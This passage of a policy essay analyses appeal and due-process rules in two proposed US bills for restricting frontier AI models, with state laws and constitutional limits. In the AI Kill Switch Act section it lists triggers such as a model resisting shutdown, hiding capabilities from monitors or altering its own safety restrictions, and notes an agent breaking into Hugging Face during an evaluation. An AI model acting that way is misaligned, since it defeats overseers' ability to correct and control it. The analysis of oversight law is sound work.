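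After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have ten days to set a schedule. The judge would ask whether the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and suing would not suspend the order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the court may stay a final order "only if" it determines that the order is unlawful, which is an unusually strict standard. A developer that meets it has practically won its case already, so the power to grant a stay adds very little. Congress could fix this by letting the court apply the four-factor test that courts usually use for stays.

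### The Fable 5 order under the bill

The bill would not have saved Anthropic much time, since the Fable 5 order lasted only 18 days. If the bill had been in force and Anthropic had applied for rescission at once, an answer would have been due on 26 June, the same day the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. A hearing decision could have taken until mid-July. These are maximum periods, and the two sides could have settled earlier.

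Anthropic would have gained more from the definition of catastrophic risk. It would have required the Secretary to connect the bypass that Amazon's researchers found to a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. He doesn't do so in the published quotations from his letter, so on the public evidence the order would probably not have met that requirement.

The bill gives mixed support to Anthropic's main argument, that rival models gave the same help. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could point out that anyone could get it from GPT-5.5. But the bill also excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere, and this exclusion applies only to sources "other than a foundation model". The government would argue that Congress did not want developers to defend one dangerous model by citing another.

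This makes some sense, because otherwise every developer could point to its competitors' models and the Secretary could restrict none of them. But restricting one model prevents little harm if equivalent models stay on sale. A better rule would let the Secretary treat equivalent models alike and require him to explain any difference in treatment.

The order might still have been issued at first even if the definition was not met, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. Anthropic would therefore have had to wait for the hearing to make most of these arguments.

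### Whether an agency could use another law

Section 8 would be the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed in any other way, and the restriction would be unenforceable. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, calls the section the "exclusive means" for such action.

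The clause's weakness is that it depends on the official's reason for acting. If the Commerce Department sent the Fable 5 letter again after the bill passed, it could say that it was controlling an export and had made no claim about a catastrophe. The developer would have to show that catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason, and would probably need the department's internal documents, which it doesn't have.

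This could mean that an official with strong evidence of a coming catastrophe would have to give reasons, offer a hearing and accept a time limit, while one worried about a smaller danger could use export controls, with no right to a hearing and little court review.

Congress could close most of the gap by extending section 8 to any order, under any law, that restricts a model because of what the model can do. Abolishing the government's other powers would go too far, because the government has good reasons to stop a developer from selling to a hostile army, for example.

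The clause is less useful against informal pressure. OpenAI, for example, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after a government request. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which could include such a request, but making a request unenforceable doesn't help a developer who was already free to refuse it.

The clause could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. The clause would prevent any other law from authorising an order on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly mentioned section 8, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't do. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer might argue that the Department of Homeland Security had no power to act on such a risk.

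### The AI Kill Switch Act

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act requires something to have gone wrong already. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that one of these events had occurred outside structured testing:

- A model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in damage.
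- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

The last two require no injury or financial loss, so many disputes would be about whether the event happened and whether it was part of a test. The bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have counted, because Amazon's researchers were testing the model and it was following their instructions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the platform, but the incident began inside an OpenAI evaluation.

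The bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train at cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes a model in the year of its release, because it earned nothing the year before. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule.

A developer that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is denied. The developer can also appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. A developer that uses the whole 48 hours will have its answer by day 7, which leaves 53 days to prepare the court case.

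This quick process suits simple mistakes. If the Secretary has confused two models, or an incident happened during a test, the developer may be able to prove it from its logs within hours. The process works poorly for technical disputes, because two days is too short for most new tests and the bill has no procedure for submitting later results.

Treating silence as refusal at least prevents the department from blocking a lawsuit by never answering. But the department would have given no reasons for its refusal, so the judges may have little to review. They might send the case back for an explanation while the model stays off.

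The bill doesn't assign the burden of proof either. A firm challenging an agency's decision in court normally has to show what is wrong with it, so the burden would probably fall on the developer. The Secretary could demand documents by subpoena, but the bill gives the developer no matching right to see the government's evidence. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, but not before or after shutting down a model.

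One provision would help a later appeal by requiring the developer to preserve the model's weights and the records of how it was running. Both sides could then re-examine the original material, as Chevron did with its steel.

The fine for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion over a year. A developer that earned more than that from a model could find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The government could ask a court to enforce the order, but the bill has no criminal penalty of its own, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

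### Choices for an appeal clause

The bills give different answers to the main questions, or none.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does cost count? | Not in the required finding | Only because the action must be "proportionate" |
| Who has the burden of proof? | The Secretary, at the hearing | Not stated |
| What reopens a case? | Facts that are new or were not reasonably available | Not stated |
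| Does the order wait for the appeal? | No | No |
| When does the order end? | After 45 days, or 90 if final, unless renewed | No end date |
| Who else has a right to speak? | Nobody | Nobody |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the better rule on cost. A developer should not be able to keep a model that poses a catastrophic risk running because a shutdown is expensive, but it should be able to argue that blocking one feature would remove the danger just as effectively as blocking the whole model. The FRONTIER Act allows partial restrictions but does not require the Secretary to choose one when it would be sufficient. It also treats a model's benefits inconsistently, because a verifier weighs them against the risk while the Secretary can suspend the same model without weighing them.

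The government should have the burden of proof for an emergency order, since the developer may have had no warning. But the developer holds most of the evidence and could win by withholding it, so this works only if the government has strong powers to obtain test results. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifiers would provide much of this evidence about the largest developers. Smaller developers would not need a verifier, even though the Secretary could suspend their models too.

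The rules for reopening a case are the easiest part to fix, because Congress could copy the FRONTIER Act's rescission clause into the AI Kill Switch Act almost unchanged. Without that clause, a developer that proved after three months that an incident never happened would have to rely on the Secretary's goodwill or on a court that may look only at the original record.

Neither bill pauses the order during an appeal, so appeals need to be decided quickly. The two timetables would work better combined, with a five-day ruling on simple factual mistakes and a 30-day hearing on technical questions. The developer could then go to a court with real power to stay the order.

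Neither bill gives outsiders much of a role. The customer that sued over Fable 5 would have had no right to join the Secretary's hearing, and someone who thought a model too dangerous could not demand an order. A verifier must report an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary doesn't have to act on the report. Requiring the Secretary to answer in writing, as the NRC does when it refuses a public petition, would take little work and leave a record.

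### State laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier AI. Trahan's summary calls them "closely related" to the federal bill. As introduced, the federal bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

These laws mainly require disclosure, so a developer is more likely to contest a penalty than the suspension of a model. In California, for example, the attorney general has to sue for the penalty, and the developer can defend itself in court. The dispute would usually be about whether the developer published what the law requires and followed its own safety framework. A test showing that the model is harmless would be of limited use, because a developer can break a reporting rule even if its model is safe.

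### Constitutional limits

A developer could also argue that an order violates the Constitution. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine this question for laws that would require approval before a model's release. They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even where the amendment applies, they expect courts to accept an approval scheme with procedural safeguards as an "administrative prior restraint".

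US law is unsettled on whether software counts as speech. In the 1990s a court agreed with Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, that software could be speech and that export licensing restricted his expression. But Mark and Scher point out that the case is not binding precedent, and that later courts have looked at how far software communicates ideas rather than simply performing a task.

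In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and the courts to decide promptly. If access to a model counted as speech, that rule would make it hard to defend a 45-day suspension with almost no court review, or the AI Kill Switch Act's failure to assign the burden of proof.

Under the major questions doctrine, agencies also need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval scheme would need new legislation. Either bill would give an emergency order a firmer legal basis than the government had when it applied a decades-old idea of an export to Fable 5.

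The paper finds little risk from the right to due process, but recommends that lawmakers define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Both are harder to define for an AI developer, who doesn't need a licence, than for the owner of Corley Bend, who has one.

### Where the bills stand

By mid-September other members of Congress had announced competing plans, including a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House was about to leave for the November elections. On 8 October Ted Lieu, the Democrat who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and Republican Brett Guthrie said they hoped to pass something before the new Congress begins on 3 January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported that Lieu doubted a comprehensive AI law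 could pass.

On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats will control the House and Lieu will become their fourth-ranking member there.

The FRONTIER Act may change more. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but no bill text had followed. The Act's lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had not said whether he would support that version. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse.
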